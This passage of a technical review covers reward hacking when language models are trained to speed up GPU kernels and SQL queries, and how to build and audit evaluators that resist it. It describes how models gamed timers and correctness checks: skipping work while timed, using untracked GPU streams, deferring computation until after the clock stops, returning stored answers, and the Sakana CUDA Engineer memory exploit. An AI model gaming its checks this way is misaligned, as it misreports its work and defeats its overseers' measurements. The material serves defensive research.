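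Whether that requirement makes sense depends on the goal. In Liu and colleagues' own example of good fusion, the model's kernels took 86 per cent of the GPU time, but the program still left a convolution to PyTorch. The model had tried to write it in Triton but could not match Nvidia's highly tuned library. Under Kevin's rules, that program would have scored zero. Leaving the convolution to PyTorch may be the right decision if the aim is a faster program, but the ban is useful for teaching the model to write convolutions, even though it gives programs like this one no reward.

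On Level 1, Woo and colleagues' own models lose at most 3 points under the check, which is the result they emphasise. On Level 2, the version that learned from DeepSeek-R1's examples falls from 77 to 23 per cent, while the version that learned from GPT-OSS loses much less. Most of this difference was there before reinforcement learning. After supervised training alone, the DeepSeek-R1 version produced a valid kernel, meaning one that passes the rules and the judge, on 55 per cent of Level 2 tasks, and the GPT-OSS version did so on 88 per cent.

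Models can also learn this habit from supervised examples. Woo and colleagues found a program in KernelBook, a widely used collection of training examples, that uses an external library for the convolution and a Triton kernel only to add a constant to each channel. KernelLLM, which was trained on this collection without reinforcement learning, produced a valid kernel within ten attempts on only 42 per cent of Level 1 tasks. It therefore makes sense to run the same checks on the supervised data before training.

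### What the TritonRL experiments isolate

None of the training comparisons by Woo and colleagues removes the functional check, so they don't show its effect as directly as the run without launch recording does. The closest comparison starts from Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, the base model of AutoTriton. Before training, this model produced a valid kernel on 49 per cent of Level 2 tasks. AutoTriton did so on 11 per cent, and the same base model trained with the TritonRL method did so on 86 per cent. AutoTriton's training apparently led the model to write code that did less of the work itself. But the two methods also differ in their supervised data and rewards, so the check may explain only part of the gap.

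In another experiment, Woo and colleagues varied which part of the answer earned which reward. The model wrote a plan and then the code. They rewarded the plan for speed and the code for correctness, in both cases only if the kernel was valid.

| Reward for the plan | Reward for the code | Valid, Level 2 | Correct, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Correctness | 63% | 23% |
| Speed | Speed | 39% | 14% |
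| Correctness | Correctness | 39% | 12% |
| Correctness | Speed | 54% | 20% |

The reasoning is that code that faithfully implements a poor plan should not lose reward for being slow. The model trained this way solved 78 per cent of Level 1 tasks, compared with 65 to 75 per cent for models that received one blended reward for the whole answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

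The choice of training tasks also mattered. A model trained only on Level 1 tasks produced valid kernels on 63 per cent of Level 2 tasks, compared with 50 per cent for one trained only on Level 2 tasks. Woo and colleagues suggest that successes on the harder tasks were too rare to learn from. Their result fits the Kevin experiments, in which small models learned shortcuts instead of improving when tasks were too hard for them.

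### Correct but pointless changes

Lazy optimization speeds up only a trivial step, producing kernels that are genuine and necessary but still not worth having. Checks for hacks pass these kernels, which is correct if the task allows partial replacement. To remedy this, Liu and colleagues combined a profiling reward with a filter, as described earlier.

The filter keeps a rollout with probability

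(PR − 0.3) / 0.1, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where PR is the profiling ratio. It drops everything below 0.3, keeps everything above 0.4 and keeps half of the rollouts at 0.35. A version with a sharp cut-off at 0.3 did worse, although it still beat training without either profiling method. With the full system, 25.6 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's Level 2 kernels beat PyTorch by at least a fifth, close to Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 26.7 per cent and GPT-5's 28.6 per cent. On Level 3 the figure was only 1.2 per cent.

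The profiling ratio works best when the step left to PyTorch is slow. Suppose the task is a simple activation function, where nearly all the time goes on moving data. If PyTorch computes the function and an identity kernel then copies the result, the two steps take about equally long. The speedup and the ratio are both 0.5, so the program passes the filter and earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. A kernel that computes the function itself and matches PyTorch's speed earns 3, but a failed attempt earns 0. In a group where no kernel correctly computes the function, training would therefore reinforce the copying program. The profiling reward reduces how often programs leave the work to PyTorch, but a separate check for useless kernels is still needed.

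Database queries have the same problem, since a rewrite can change a query's text without changing what the database does. Huang and Miao's SPA screens out trivial rewrites by edit distance and by execution plan. Edit distance counts the small changes needed to turn one text into another. It exposes a copy with a few altered spaces, but renaming every table produces a large distance with no effect on speed. Conversely, adding the word ALL to a UNION is a small edit that can save a lot of work, because the database no longer removes duplicates. The change is correct when there are no duplicates to remove.

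The execution plan is better evidence because it describes the steps the database will actually take. It serves the same purpose as the launch record for kernels, and a database can usually show its plan without running the query. A new plan may still be slower than the old one, but without the reward for changing the plan, SPA's smaller model gained almost no speed.

In Diff-SQL, Lin and colleagues instead give a small penalty of −0.1 to an edit that leaves the query unchanged. Given the system's rewards for right and wrong results, an edit that runs scores above −0.1 on average only if it has more than a 27 per cent chance of being right. On harder queries, where the chance is lower, the policy scores higher by changing nothing. If seven edits in a group return wrong results and one changes nothing, the empty edit is the only rollout that scores above the group mean, so the update reinforces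 it despite the penalty.

Leaving the query unchanged may be acceptable when the model starts from a working query, because some queries have no faster form. A larger penalty for unchanged queries would push the policy towards risky edits in those cases. Training on queries with a known faster version can reduce this conflict between discouraging unchanged output and avoiding risky edits.

### Would a minimum speedup be enough?

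A simpler solution would be a collapsed reward, which gives no credit below a certain speedup. Makora's six types would then usually get no reward, because PyTorch still does the work and the program can't run much faster than the reference. The threshold has to be clearly above 1, since timing noise would put a plain copy above a threshold of exactly 1 about half the time. A threshold of 1.2 would also exclude much of the lazy optimization.

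The speedup bar doesn't catch a program that skips work only while the clock is running, because the program appears very fast. Only a check on what ran can expose it. The bar also doesn't stop a candidate from handing the task to something faster than the reference. KernelBench's usual baseline runs PyTorch's operations one at a time, and PyTorch's own compiler can often speed them up without a new kernel. Measuring against the compiled version removes that advantage, but it also makes the bar much harder to clear, as Liu and colleagues found on Level 2. The table gives the percentage of kernels that were correct and reached each speedup.

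| Speedup required | Their 14B model, ordinary PyTorch | Their 14B model, compiled PyTorch | GPT-5, ordinary PyTorch | GPT-5, compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 49.2 | 23.5 | 46.7 | 22.1 |
| 1.2 | 25.6 | 1.9 | 28.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 1.5 |

Just matching the compiler's speed is about as hard as beating ordinary PyTorch by a fifth. Liu and colleagues point out that trivial changes rarely achieve this.

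A high speed threshold also brings back the problem of groups with no signal. Before reinforcement learning, 8.8 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's Level 2 kernels matched ordinary PyTorch, 5.6 per cent beat it by a fifth and 1.8 per cent by half. If those rates applied equally to every task, 23 per cent of groups of sixteen would contain no success at the lowest threshold, 40 per cent at the middle one and 75 per cent at the highest. The real shares would be larger, because successes cluster on the easier tasks.

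Kevin's early experiments also suggest that it helps to give some credit for slow but correct kernels. With a correctness bonus of 1, the model concentrated on kernels that were correct but not fast, and its reward levelled off and later fell. The reward also levelled off with no bonus, and Baronio and colleagues settled on 0.3. A strict speed requirement would give slow kernels even less credit than they received with no bonus.

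For SQL queries and ordinary programs, a speed threshold and a sound equivalence check may well be enough, because an equivalent query that really runs faster is valuable however the model arrived at it, and no rule requires the model to write any particular part itself. Kernel training usually has such a rule, so even with a speed threshold it needs a launch record and some check on what the kernel contributes.

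## Timing programs reliably and protecting the clock

The checks so far examine what a program computes, but the speed reward depends on its measured running time. Evaluators usually check a program in one run and time it in others, so a sound correctness check protects the reward only if the program does the same work in every run. The normalisation kernel in the previous section, for example, skipped its computation in the timed mode.

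Comparing outputs also doesn't help if a program can affect the timer. A correct kernel that is no faster than PyTorch would appear ten times faster if the timer missed nine-tenths of its running time, and its outputs would still pass.

The following order guards against both problems:

1. Isolate the candidate. Run it in its own process, on a processor that no other job is using, with no access to the evaluator's code, clock or expected answers.
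2. Check its outputs, and reject it without timing if they are wrong.
3. Time it on fresh inputs. Prepare them before the clock starts, and stop the clock only when all the candidate's work has finished.
4. Check the outputs of the timed runs as well.
5. Calculate the score only if both checks succeed.

Checking every timed output would be slow when a program runs thousands of times. A random sample is enough if the score uses the median time, because a program can lower its median substantially only by skipping work in about half its runs or more. If those runs give wrong outputs, the chance that ten randomly chosen outputs are all correct is less than one in a thousand. The program must not be able to detect or predict which runs the evaluator will check.

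The reference program should run under the same conditions as the optimised one, because the speedup is the ratio of their running times and an error in either distorts it.

### Timing noise

Even a program that does not tamper with the clock takes a different time on each run. Other jobs compete for the processor and memory, chips change speed as they warm up, and data left in a fast cache makes the next run quicker. Chambon and colleagues cite a result from the work on PIE in which identical code appeared to run 1.91 times faster in one measurement than in another.

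Training can amplify small timing differences. Suppose all sixteen rollouts in a group are copies of one program, and the reward rises continuously with speed. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then gives the copy that happened to run fastest an advantage of about 1.8 on average, however small the timing differences were.

In the competition problems that Chambon and colleagues used, the original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and only one in twenty took longer than 0.145 seconds. A delay of 0.03 seconds lengthens an average test by a third. The researchers first timed programs on the machines running the training, where the tests competed with the model for resources. When they reran unchanged programs there, each program's rank against human solutions moved by 41.2 percentile points on average. A program from the middle of the ranking could land near either end, so a reward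 for reaching the fastest 30 per cent would depend largely on luck.

They could not correct these timings afterwards. Using 36,660 pairs of measurements, they tried to predict a program's time on an isolated machine from its time on a training machine. The fitted formulas did worse than always guessing the average.

The researchers therefore moved the tests to a separate cluster that isolates each run. Short-term variation became small, but the speed of the whole service still drifted, and they had timed the human solutions earlier. For example, if everything now takes 20 per cent longer, a program that takes 1.2 seconds today should be compared with human solutions recorded at 1.0 seconds. Rescaling the times and adding an offset corrected most of the drift, raising the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order.

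The researchers also compared 17 ways of turning timings into a ranking and chose the average percentile across tests. With it, repeating a measurement moved a program's score by about 3 points, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart on average, so a threshold at the 30th percentile mostly separates fast programs from slow ones.

### Larger tests, simulation and repeated runs

Larger inputs make a fixed delay matter less. With the large tests that Chambon and colleagues generated, one test in twenty took longer than 1.296 seconds, about nine times the figure for the original tests. Larger inputs also reveal differences between algorithms. On the original tests, the running times of human-written solutions varied enough to support a speed reward on at most 3.8 per cent of problems, compared with 48.2 per cent on the new ones. Training on problems without that variation cut the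 p30 score by a relative 43.5 per cent after 5,000 steps, even with the same ranking reward.

However, the measured time still includes everything the program does, such as reading its input. Chambon and colleagues had a language model classify 174 pairs of solutions by why one was faster. In 47 per cent of the pairs, the speed-trained model's solution was faster because of its input and output handling, and in only 6 per cent because of an improved algorithm. These savings are real, but a builder who mainly wants better algorithms needs tests on which computation takes most of the running time.

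Measuring simulated time removes timing noise. Ramasubramanian and colleagues measure C++ programs with gem5, software that simulates a processor and counts its clock ticks. The same program always gets the same count, however busy the real machine is. A copy of the original program therefore gets a reward of exactly 1, and in a group of sixteen copies each has zero advantage, whereas noisy timing would rank them by luck. All rollouts for a problem run on the same test case, the largest one available. The software stops any program that uses more than three times the original's ticks and gives it no reward.

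However, simulating a program takes far longer than running it. The researchers excluded test cases on which the original needs more than 14 billion ticks, or only 0.014 seconds at gem5's default of a trillion ticks per second. A simulated processor also differs from any real one, so a policy could learn changes that help only in the simulator. Detailed simulation would usually be too slow for training on GPU kernels or large database queries.

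Averaging repeated runs reduces independent timing errors, but slowly. If single timings vary by 10 per cent, it takes 100 runs to bring the error of the average down to 1 per cent. Repetition does not help when the machine is slow throughout the candidate's runs and fast throughout the reference's.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, dealt with both problems while training a model to speed up GPU code. Each candidate had a GPU to itself for 30 minutes. Each round ran both the candidate and the reference in random order, so that neither always benefited from a warm machine. This allowed tens of thousands to a million rounds, depending on the kernel.

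The software then divided the measured speedups into seven batches and discarded the evaluation if the variance of the batch averages was above 0.005 (a standard deviation of about 0.07). The reward was the median of the seven averages, rounded towards 1, so that 1.118 became 1.11 and 0.992 became 1.00. Large speedups still occasionally appeared by accident, so any speedup above 3, or more than twice the previous record, needed a second measurement on another GPU, and the two results had to agree within 10 per cent. At 30 minutes per candidate, a group of sixteen rollouts would take eight GPU-hours.

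### Neutral bands and caps

A builder who cannot afford that much measurement can make the reward less sensitive to small differences. Huang and Miao do this in SPA with a neutral band of 10 per cent on either side of the original speed. With S as the speedup, the speed score is

- tanh(ln(S/0.9)) if S is below 0.9
- 0 if S is between 0.9 and 1.1
- tanh(ln(S/1.1)) if S is above 1.1

A speedup of 1.05 gets a reward of 0, 1.2 gets 0.09, and 2 gets 0.54. A rewrite that runs at half the original speed gets −0.53. The reward starts from zero at the edge of the 10 per cent band, so a measurement just outside the band changes it very little. Huang and Miao chose 10 per cent because, in their training data, rewrites more than 10 per cent faster had usually changed the database's execution plan.

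The band makes rankings based on noise less frequent, but those that remain may be no less harmful. SPA divides by the group's standard deviation, so if noise pushes one rewrite just past the edge of the band while all the others tie, the update still strongly reinforces that rewrite.

Timing noise may also exceed the band. SPA's database workers run separately, but during training they share one machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, so a query can look slow because another worker is busy. SPA times only rewrites that pass its other checks, which also limits this load. For their final evaluation, Huang and Miao ran each query once as a warm-up and averaged three further runs.

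Caps, such as the one Liu and colleagues use, limit the effect of rare, very large timing errors. But a faulty reading can still earn the maximum reward, so a cap cannot correct for a clock that is always wrong in the same direction.

### Gaps that a program can exploit

Noise makes a program look faster on some runs and slower on others. A flaw in the evaluator can make it look many times faster on every run, and repeating the measurement increases precision without correcting that error.

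A timer can also miss work that finishes after it stops. The main program queues operations for the GPU and carries on before they finish. If the timer tracks only one queue, it misses work in the others, as well as any work the program postpones until the output is read. The evaluator therefore has to wait until the GPU is idle and the output values have been computed before it stops the timer.

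**Results can also carry over from earlier runs.** If every timed run uses the same input, a program can compute the answer once and return it from memory afterwards. The candidate may also be able to read the reference's answers if they remain in memory, a gap that Baronio and colleagues found while training Kevin. Earlier runs can also speed up programs that don't exploit the test. A database keeps recently used data in memory, so a rewritten query may run faster only because the original query has just loaded the same tables. Fresh inputs and cleared memory prevent the exploits, and a warm-up run or a random order makes the comparison fair.

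A candidate program that shares a process with its evaluator may be able to access and change the problem size, the expected answers, the comparison or the clock. Running the evaluator in a separate process gives it its own copy of all of these. The evaluator should then accept only output data from the candidate.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of this kind happened in a search system, not in reinforcement learning. On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used several existing language models to write CUDA kernels. The system kept the fastest kernels that passed its tests and showed them to the models as examples for the next attempt. Like a reward, this process selects for speed, but it leaves the models unchanged.

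*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. The largest speedups attracted the most attention, and the project page listed them as up to 381 times for instance normalisation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices. Lange and colleagues also released about 30,000 of the kernels.

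According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the released kernels found that the system had avoided the correctness check. By 24 February, Sakana had confirmed this in a statement, which appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let a number of kernels escape the check. The company apologised and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real improvement was closer to 10 to 100 per cent in preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

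More careful averaging would not have exposed the problem. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) notes that Sakana had averaged its timings over 2,000 runs. The paper compares a newer system with Sakana's archive on 59 tasks, after a review of the old kernels. For each task, it uses the fastest kernel that Sakana had recorded as correct and that neither exploits the evaluation nor merely calls PyTorch.

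Lange, Sun and colleagues published the full correction in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a revised system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and measured an average speedup of 3.13. When they left out tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels for the flawed tasks had appeared 50 to 120 times faster than PyTorch. Sakana's announcement page now carries the paper's abstract in place of the original claims.

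The system had changed since February, so the two averages are not a recount of the February results. The drop also had causes other than bad timing. Some of the excluded tasks had the tiny or nearly constant outputs described earlier, and others had an inefficient PyTorch version that was easy to beat. Timing was also unreliable on small kernels, where the CPU can take longer to launch the work than the GPU takes to do it. The measured speedup is then a poor guide to the kernel's own speed.

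The researchers built a benchmark, robust-kbench, to address these faults. It tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, measures running time in more than one way, and uses tasks from real neural networks. On this benchmark, the system's best kernels for the forward pass (the computation a network does when in use) ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch.

### CUDA-L1

Li, Wang and colleagues found similar problems during reinforcement learning. Their model learned first from working examples written by other models, then from its own successful kernels, and finally from a speed reward under GRPO. In this last stage, the prompt also included earlier kernels with their measured speedups, and the model had to explain why some were faster before it wrote a new one.

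In the first version of this training, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8 per cent) exploited a gap in KernelBench's timer. The timer followed only the GPU's main *stream*, or queue of work, and these kernels did work in other streams. The overall speedup appeared to be 18 times. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop this, so the researchers changed the timer to wait for the kernel's other streams before recording the end time. The published fix first has to identify the streams the kernel created. Waiting for the whole GPU to become idle would avoid that step.

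Users on GitHub then pointed out that some kernels returned an object that did its computation only when the correctness check read it, after the clock had stopped. The evaluator now requires kernels to return an ordinary PyTorch array, on the right device, with memory allocated to it. Other kernels reduced the problem size set by the task, or returned stored results when a new input occupied the same memory address as an old one. The stored results should have failed the comparison, but a few were within the allowed tolerance of the right answer.

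The researchers added three more general defences:

- A separate language model examines the code whenever the reward jumps sharply, and judges whether the code exploits the evaluation.
- A database collects every hack found so far. The checking model sees the three stored cases most similar to the code it is examining.
- *Reward smoothing* subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and limits the result to the range from −1.5 to 1.5.

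The limit of 1.5 is in standard deviations, because it applies after the division. Li, Wang and colleagues justify it as if it were a speedup, saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already a significant improvement. GRPO also normalises the scores again within each group, which can undo the smoothing. A single hack among otherwise equal rollouts gets the same final advantage with or without the limit. Smoothing helps when the other rollouts differ, because it preserves more of the difference between them. It has the same effect on genuine breakthroughs.

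With the repairs in place, the final kernels had an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. The median is the safer figure because the average includes one kernel with a speedup of 120, as well as results from flawed KernelBench tasks on which Lange and colleagues later found fake speedups. An extreme speedup can still be legitimate. On the diagonal-matrix task from the introduction, CUDA-L1's kernel used the same legitimate shortcut and ran 64 times faster than the reference. An automatic rule against large speedups would have rejected it, so surprising results should be inspected more closely.

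### Detecting a trick or removing the opportunity

CUDA-L1's checking model and its database can detect a trick only if it resembles a known case or the model can infer it from the code. The model also examines only large jumps in reward, so a kernel with a false 20 per cent gain may never be checked. The table separates such checks from changes that make tricks useless.

| Defence | What it does | What it leaves open |
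|---|---|---|
| Checking model with a database of hacks | Detects tricks similar to known ones | New tricks and small false gains |
| Tests of the output's type and memory | Detect known ways to postpone work | Other ways to postpone it |
| Second measurement on another GPU | Detects accidental speedups | Tricks that work on any GPU |
| Cap or reward smoothing | Limits the gain from some tricks | The trick still earns reward |
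| Clock that waits for the whole GPU and reads the output | Removes the gain from postponed work | Stored results |
| Fresh inputs, with a check of the timed outputs | Removes the gain from stored results | Errors within the tolerance |
| Separate process without access to the evaluator | Removes the means to alter the evaluation | Faults in the isolation itself |

The last three defences should take priority because they do not depend on anyone having seen the trick before. They add some overhead. For instance, reading the output takes time, so the evaluator has to read the reference's output in the same way. Detection is still useful for finding gaps the builder has overlooked. Each case it finds should lead to a change in the evaluator as well as a new entry in the database.

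A better-behaved starting model reduces the problem but does not remove it. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploited flaws in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model tested, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1 per cent, and models from several other developers were above 10 per cent. These rates may not carry over to kernel writing. But in a training run with about 500 attempts per problem, even 0.8 per cent would mean about four hacks per problem, and a speed reward would reinforce any that succeeded.

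### Timing a kernel inside a full framework

Another way to remove opportunities to cheat the timer is to time the whole system that uses the kernel. In RealisticTritonBench, Huang and colleagues run the accuracy test described earlier and also measure how long the system takes to produce its first token and each later one with the generated kernel in place. Postponing work gains nothing, because the next step of the computation needs the kernel's output. Reusing a stored result from an earlier input would corrupt the model's answers and lower its accuracy score.

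To succeed, a kernel must pass the unit tests, preserve the model's accuracy, and reach at least 0.98 times the speed of the human-written version on both time measures. The 2 per cent allowance covers timing noise, which was about 1 per cent across three runs. The researchers tested five models or model settings on the 31 tasks. On average, 43.23 per cent of the kernels passed all the unit tests, but only 18.71 per cent met every requirement. The best performer, Qwen3.5, succeeded on 25.81 per cent of the tasks.

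The gap between the two averages shows how much a test of the kernel alone can overstate its practical value. It does not measure cheating, because Huang and colleagues did not count hacks, and many of the failed kernels probably involved no cheating but lost accuracy or speed in the full system.

Among kernels that passed the unit tests, the average speedup was 1.06 for the first token and 0.96 for later ones. The first-token average would be 0.98 without GPT-5.4, whose figure of 1.375 comes from only a few tasks. The baseline is demanding because it is code that kernel experts had already reviewed and accepted, so a speedup of 1 means the model's kernel was as fast as the accepted code.

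Whole-system timing would give a weak reward signal in training. If a kernel accounts for 5 per cent of the total running time, doubling its speed makes the system only 2.6 per cent faster, which is not far above the noise. The same kernel could become 40 per cent slower and still meet the 0.98 requirement. Loading a full framework for every rollout would also be slow. Whole-system timing is better suited to a final test of the most promising kernels, while the training reward still depends on timing the kernel itself with a well-protected clock.

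## Testing the gate before and during training

Even if each part of a gate looks sound, the builder can learn how often the whole gate errs only by running it on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. This audit can start before there is a policy to train.

### An audit with known answers

1. Collect programs known to be correct. Include unusual and heavily optimised ones, because the gate will have to accept such programs in training.
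2. Make buggy variants of them, called *mutants*, by changing one thing at a time, such as deleting a filter or ending a loop one step early.
3. Write hacks on purpose, such as a program that returns a stored answer.
4. Run every program through the complete gate, with the time limits and machine load of real training.
5. Calculate the share of wrong programs that the gate accepts and the share of correct programs that it rejects, separately for each type.
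6. Repair the gate, then test it on programs that played no part in the repair.

The labels have to be right, and a mutant can still be correct, for instance if the deleted filter removed nothing. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this when they audited the KernelBench check in *Measuring the Checker*. They used fixed rules to insert 10,303 faults into correct CUDA code for 188 of the benchmark's problems, but counted only the 7,384 for which they had a *witness*, a valid input on which the faulty kernel demonstrably fails.

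The official check, which used five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, missed 16.9 per cent of these faults. It missed 8.7 per cent of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, 22.9 per cent of faults at the edges of the data, 27.8 per cent of faults in how threads wait for one another, and 78.6 per cent of faults in numerical precision. An audit that only swapped operators would have made the check look much better than it is.

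The safest way to get correct programs for testing the gate is to rewrite a correct program in ways that cannot change its result. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) used rewrites of this kind to test verifiers of mathematical answers, so every rejection was a proven error. Four widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same answers.

False rejects matter for kernels too. Du and colleagues reconstructed Sarkar's method of testing kernels from its published description. The reconstruction caught more faults than the official check, but it also rejected correct kernels 107 times, because its largest inputs pushed ordinary rounding error past the tolerance. An audit that measured only false accepts would have shown the improvement but missed these rejections.

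The same researchers used the faults to choose better tests. Testing each problem with one input of the original kind and one selected for that problem caught 98.0 per cent of the faults. When they selected inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, the figure was 94.8 per cent, which is the better guide to how many new faults the tests would catch.

The builder also has to decide in advance which inputs a program must handle. In *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), 548 of 838 published CUDA kernels passed five random tests. In a fuller set of tests, 136 of those 548 failed in the 32-bit format they were written for. Another 362 failed only on 16-bit inputs, which most of their publishers had never promised to support. Counting those 16-bit failures as errors would raise the share of accepted kernels judged incorrect from 25 to 91 per cent. The researchers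 also recorded faults in the test system as inconclusive, not as kernel failures.

Each error rate needs a confidence interval. If the gate errs on a share p of n programs, the 95 per cent *Wilson interval* is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This formula still works when the gate makes no errors in the sample, and its upper limit is then z²/(n + z²). If the gate rejects none of 30 correct programs, its true false-rejection rate could be as high as 11 per cent, while with none of 1,000 rejected the limit falls to about 0.4 per cent. The formula treats the programs as independent, but mutants of one problem tend to pass or fail together. Resampling whole problems gives an interval that accounts for this.

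### Hidden copies of a database

*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) reports an audit of this kind for a model that writes SQL queries from questions. The check is the same as in query rewriting, although the task is not to make queries faster.

One question was how many distinct customers had bought groceries in 2025, but the model's query counted orders instead. In the database the model could access, every buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10. In an altered copy, two of the customers had placed five orders between them, and the right answer was 12, but the query returned 15.

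The researchers' reward runs each query on the original database and on K hidden copies, usually two. Let C₀ be 1 if the query matches the reference on the original and 0 if it does not, with C₁ to C_K defined in the same way for the copies. The reward is the product

R = C₀ × C₁ × … × C_K

so a single mismatch reduces it to zero. The policy can explore the original but never sees the copies.

Each copy changes one thing in the part of the data the question concerns. Some changes alter the right answer, for example by adding customers, so a query that returns a stored answer fails. Others keep the right answer the same but add rows that expose a particular bug. For example, splitting a payment into two instalments exposes a query that counts an order once per payment. The researchers compared every reference answer with the output of a separate Python program, so that a faulty reference would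 not distort the audit.

They tested 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 mutants and 2,839 hacks.

| Databases used in the check | Mutants earning full reward | Hacks earning full reward | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0 |
| Original and randomly chosen copies | 16.8% (interval 15.2–18.6) | 1.9% (interval 1.5–2.5) | 0 |
| Original and copies chosen to catch these mutants | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0 |

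The middle row is the fair test, because the copies in the last row were made in response to the bugs in the audit. A different generator, built without reference to the types of bug, did about as well as the random copies. It let through 17.2 per cent of mutants and 2.3 per cent of hacks.

The 54.1 per cent depends on which hacks the researchers chose to write. Of the 2,839 hacks, 1,302 returned a stored answer, 235 picked out rows by hard-coded ID numbers and 1,302 returned nothing. Judging by the counts, all of the first two types and none of the third passed on the original database, so the rate would have been 100 per cent without the empty queries. No stored answer passed on the hidden copies, but 54 of the 235 queries with hard-coded IDs did, because their copies happened to keep the same rows.

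Overall rates also hide differences among the mutants. The random copies cut the pass rate from 8.6 to 1.1 per cent for queries that counted rows instead of customers, but left it at 40 per cent for queries that wrongly included customers without orders. A builder can use the pass rate for each type of error to choose which copy to add next. When Rai and colleagues added a copy with orders moved to the first and last days of the year, the share of date errors earning full reward fell from 92.1 to 32.9 per cent, again without a false reject.

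A single database with 150 customers, as many as the original and two copies combined, let through only 7.8 per cent of mutants, fewer than the random copies did, but it still rewarded every stored answer and every hard-coded ID. More data makes an accidental match less likely, but a policy that has already seen the answer can still pass. Making the hidden copies large should help with both problems.

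### A stricter check that trained no better model

Rai and colleagues then trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model with GRPO, three times with the original database alone and three times with hidden copies. They used a softer reward than the product:

R = C₀ × (C₁ + … + C_K) / K

A query that matches on the original and on one of two copies receives half the reward. The table shows the percentage of answers to 331 new questions that were correct on the original and on four further copies. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 9.4%.

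| Run | Trained on original only | Trained with hidden copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.7 | 9.0 | −3.7 |
| Second | 7.6 | 8.8 | +1.2 |
| Third | 14.7 | 7.6 | −7.2 |
| All three | 11.7 | 8.4 | −3.2 |

The stricter reward did not help, and whether it did harm is unclear. An interval that accounts only for the choice of questions runs from −4.7 to −1.8, which suggests clear harm, but one that treats each pair of runs as a single observation runs from −13.7 to +7.3. The first and second pairs, taken alone, would have led to opposite conclusions. On Spider, a public collection of questions, the copies gained 1.6 points on average, though one run again moved in the opposite direction.

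The researchers' likely explanation is that the two rewards hardly differed in practice. Between 84 and 88 per cent of rollouts matched on the original database, and only 5 to 8 per cent of those matches failed on a copy, so the rewards disagreed on about 5 to 7 per cent of rollouts. In one run with 240 groups, 28 had a non-zero advantage under the softer reward, and 26 would have had one under the original-only reward. Under either reward, nearly nine-tenths of the groups provided no learning signal.

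They also trained on 36 hard prompts where 89 per cent of the model's initial matches were wrong, this time with the strict product and one run per reward. The share of rollouts that matched on the original database but failed on a copy rose from 58.8 to 72.9 per cent when the reward used the original database alone, but stayed at about 53 per cent with the product. Withholding reward from wrong queries does not supply correct ones to reinforce, and accuracy on the test questions was no better with the product, at 6.3 per cent compared with 7.1 per cent with the original database alone.

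In another pilot, the researchers put a table of saved answers in each database and used supervised examples to teach the model to read it. Reinforcement learning then cut these reads from 16.9 per cent of test answers to about 2 per cent under both rewards. The original-only reward rewarded 39 of 60 such reads during training, but the reads averaged 0.65 and other rollouts averaged 0.88, so the hack had no advantage to reinforce.

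### Which errors training reinforces

Zhang (2026) found a similar near-null result with ordinary programs in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used about a hundred generated tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems scored with the stronger tests, the models trained with the two sets of tests differed by only 0.20 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

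The wrong programs that earned reward mostly contained varied mistakes that the model already made before training, and the share of such programs did not grow. When both correct and wrong programs in a group passed the gate, they all earned the same reward, so the update favoured neither kind.

A speed reward would break that tie because it favours wrong programs that skip work. These two results are therefore weak evidence that a speed-trained model can do without a strict gate. The kernel experiment by Liu and colleagues is a closer match because its reward included speed, and its run without a launch check soon stopped improving.

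Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that an error's rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. In one experiment they describe, the verifier for an arithmetic task wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. A model trained with this verifier got 0.6 per cent of answers right, compared with 85.6 per cent for one trained with a correct verifier. When the fault occurred only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

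Before training, a builder can audit the model's outputs to find the problems where it is likely to earn reward for wrong code. Zhang sampled sixteen attempts at each problem from the untrained model and calculated what share of the attempts that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. This share predicted well which problems would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems the audit flagged, 45.9 per cent of rewarded rollouts failed the strong tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the rest.

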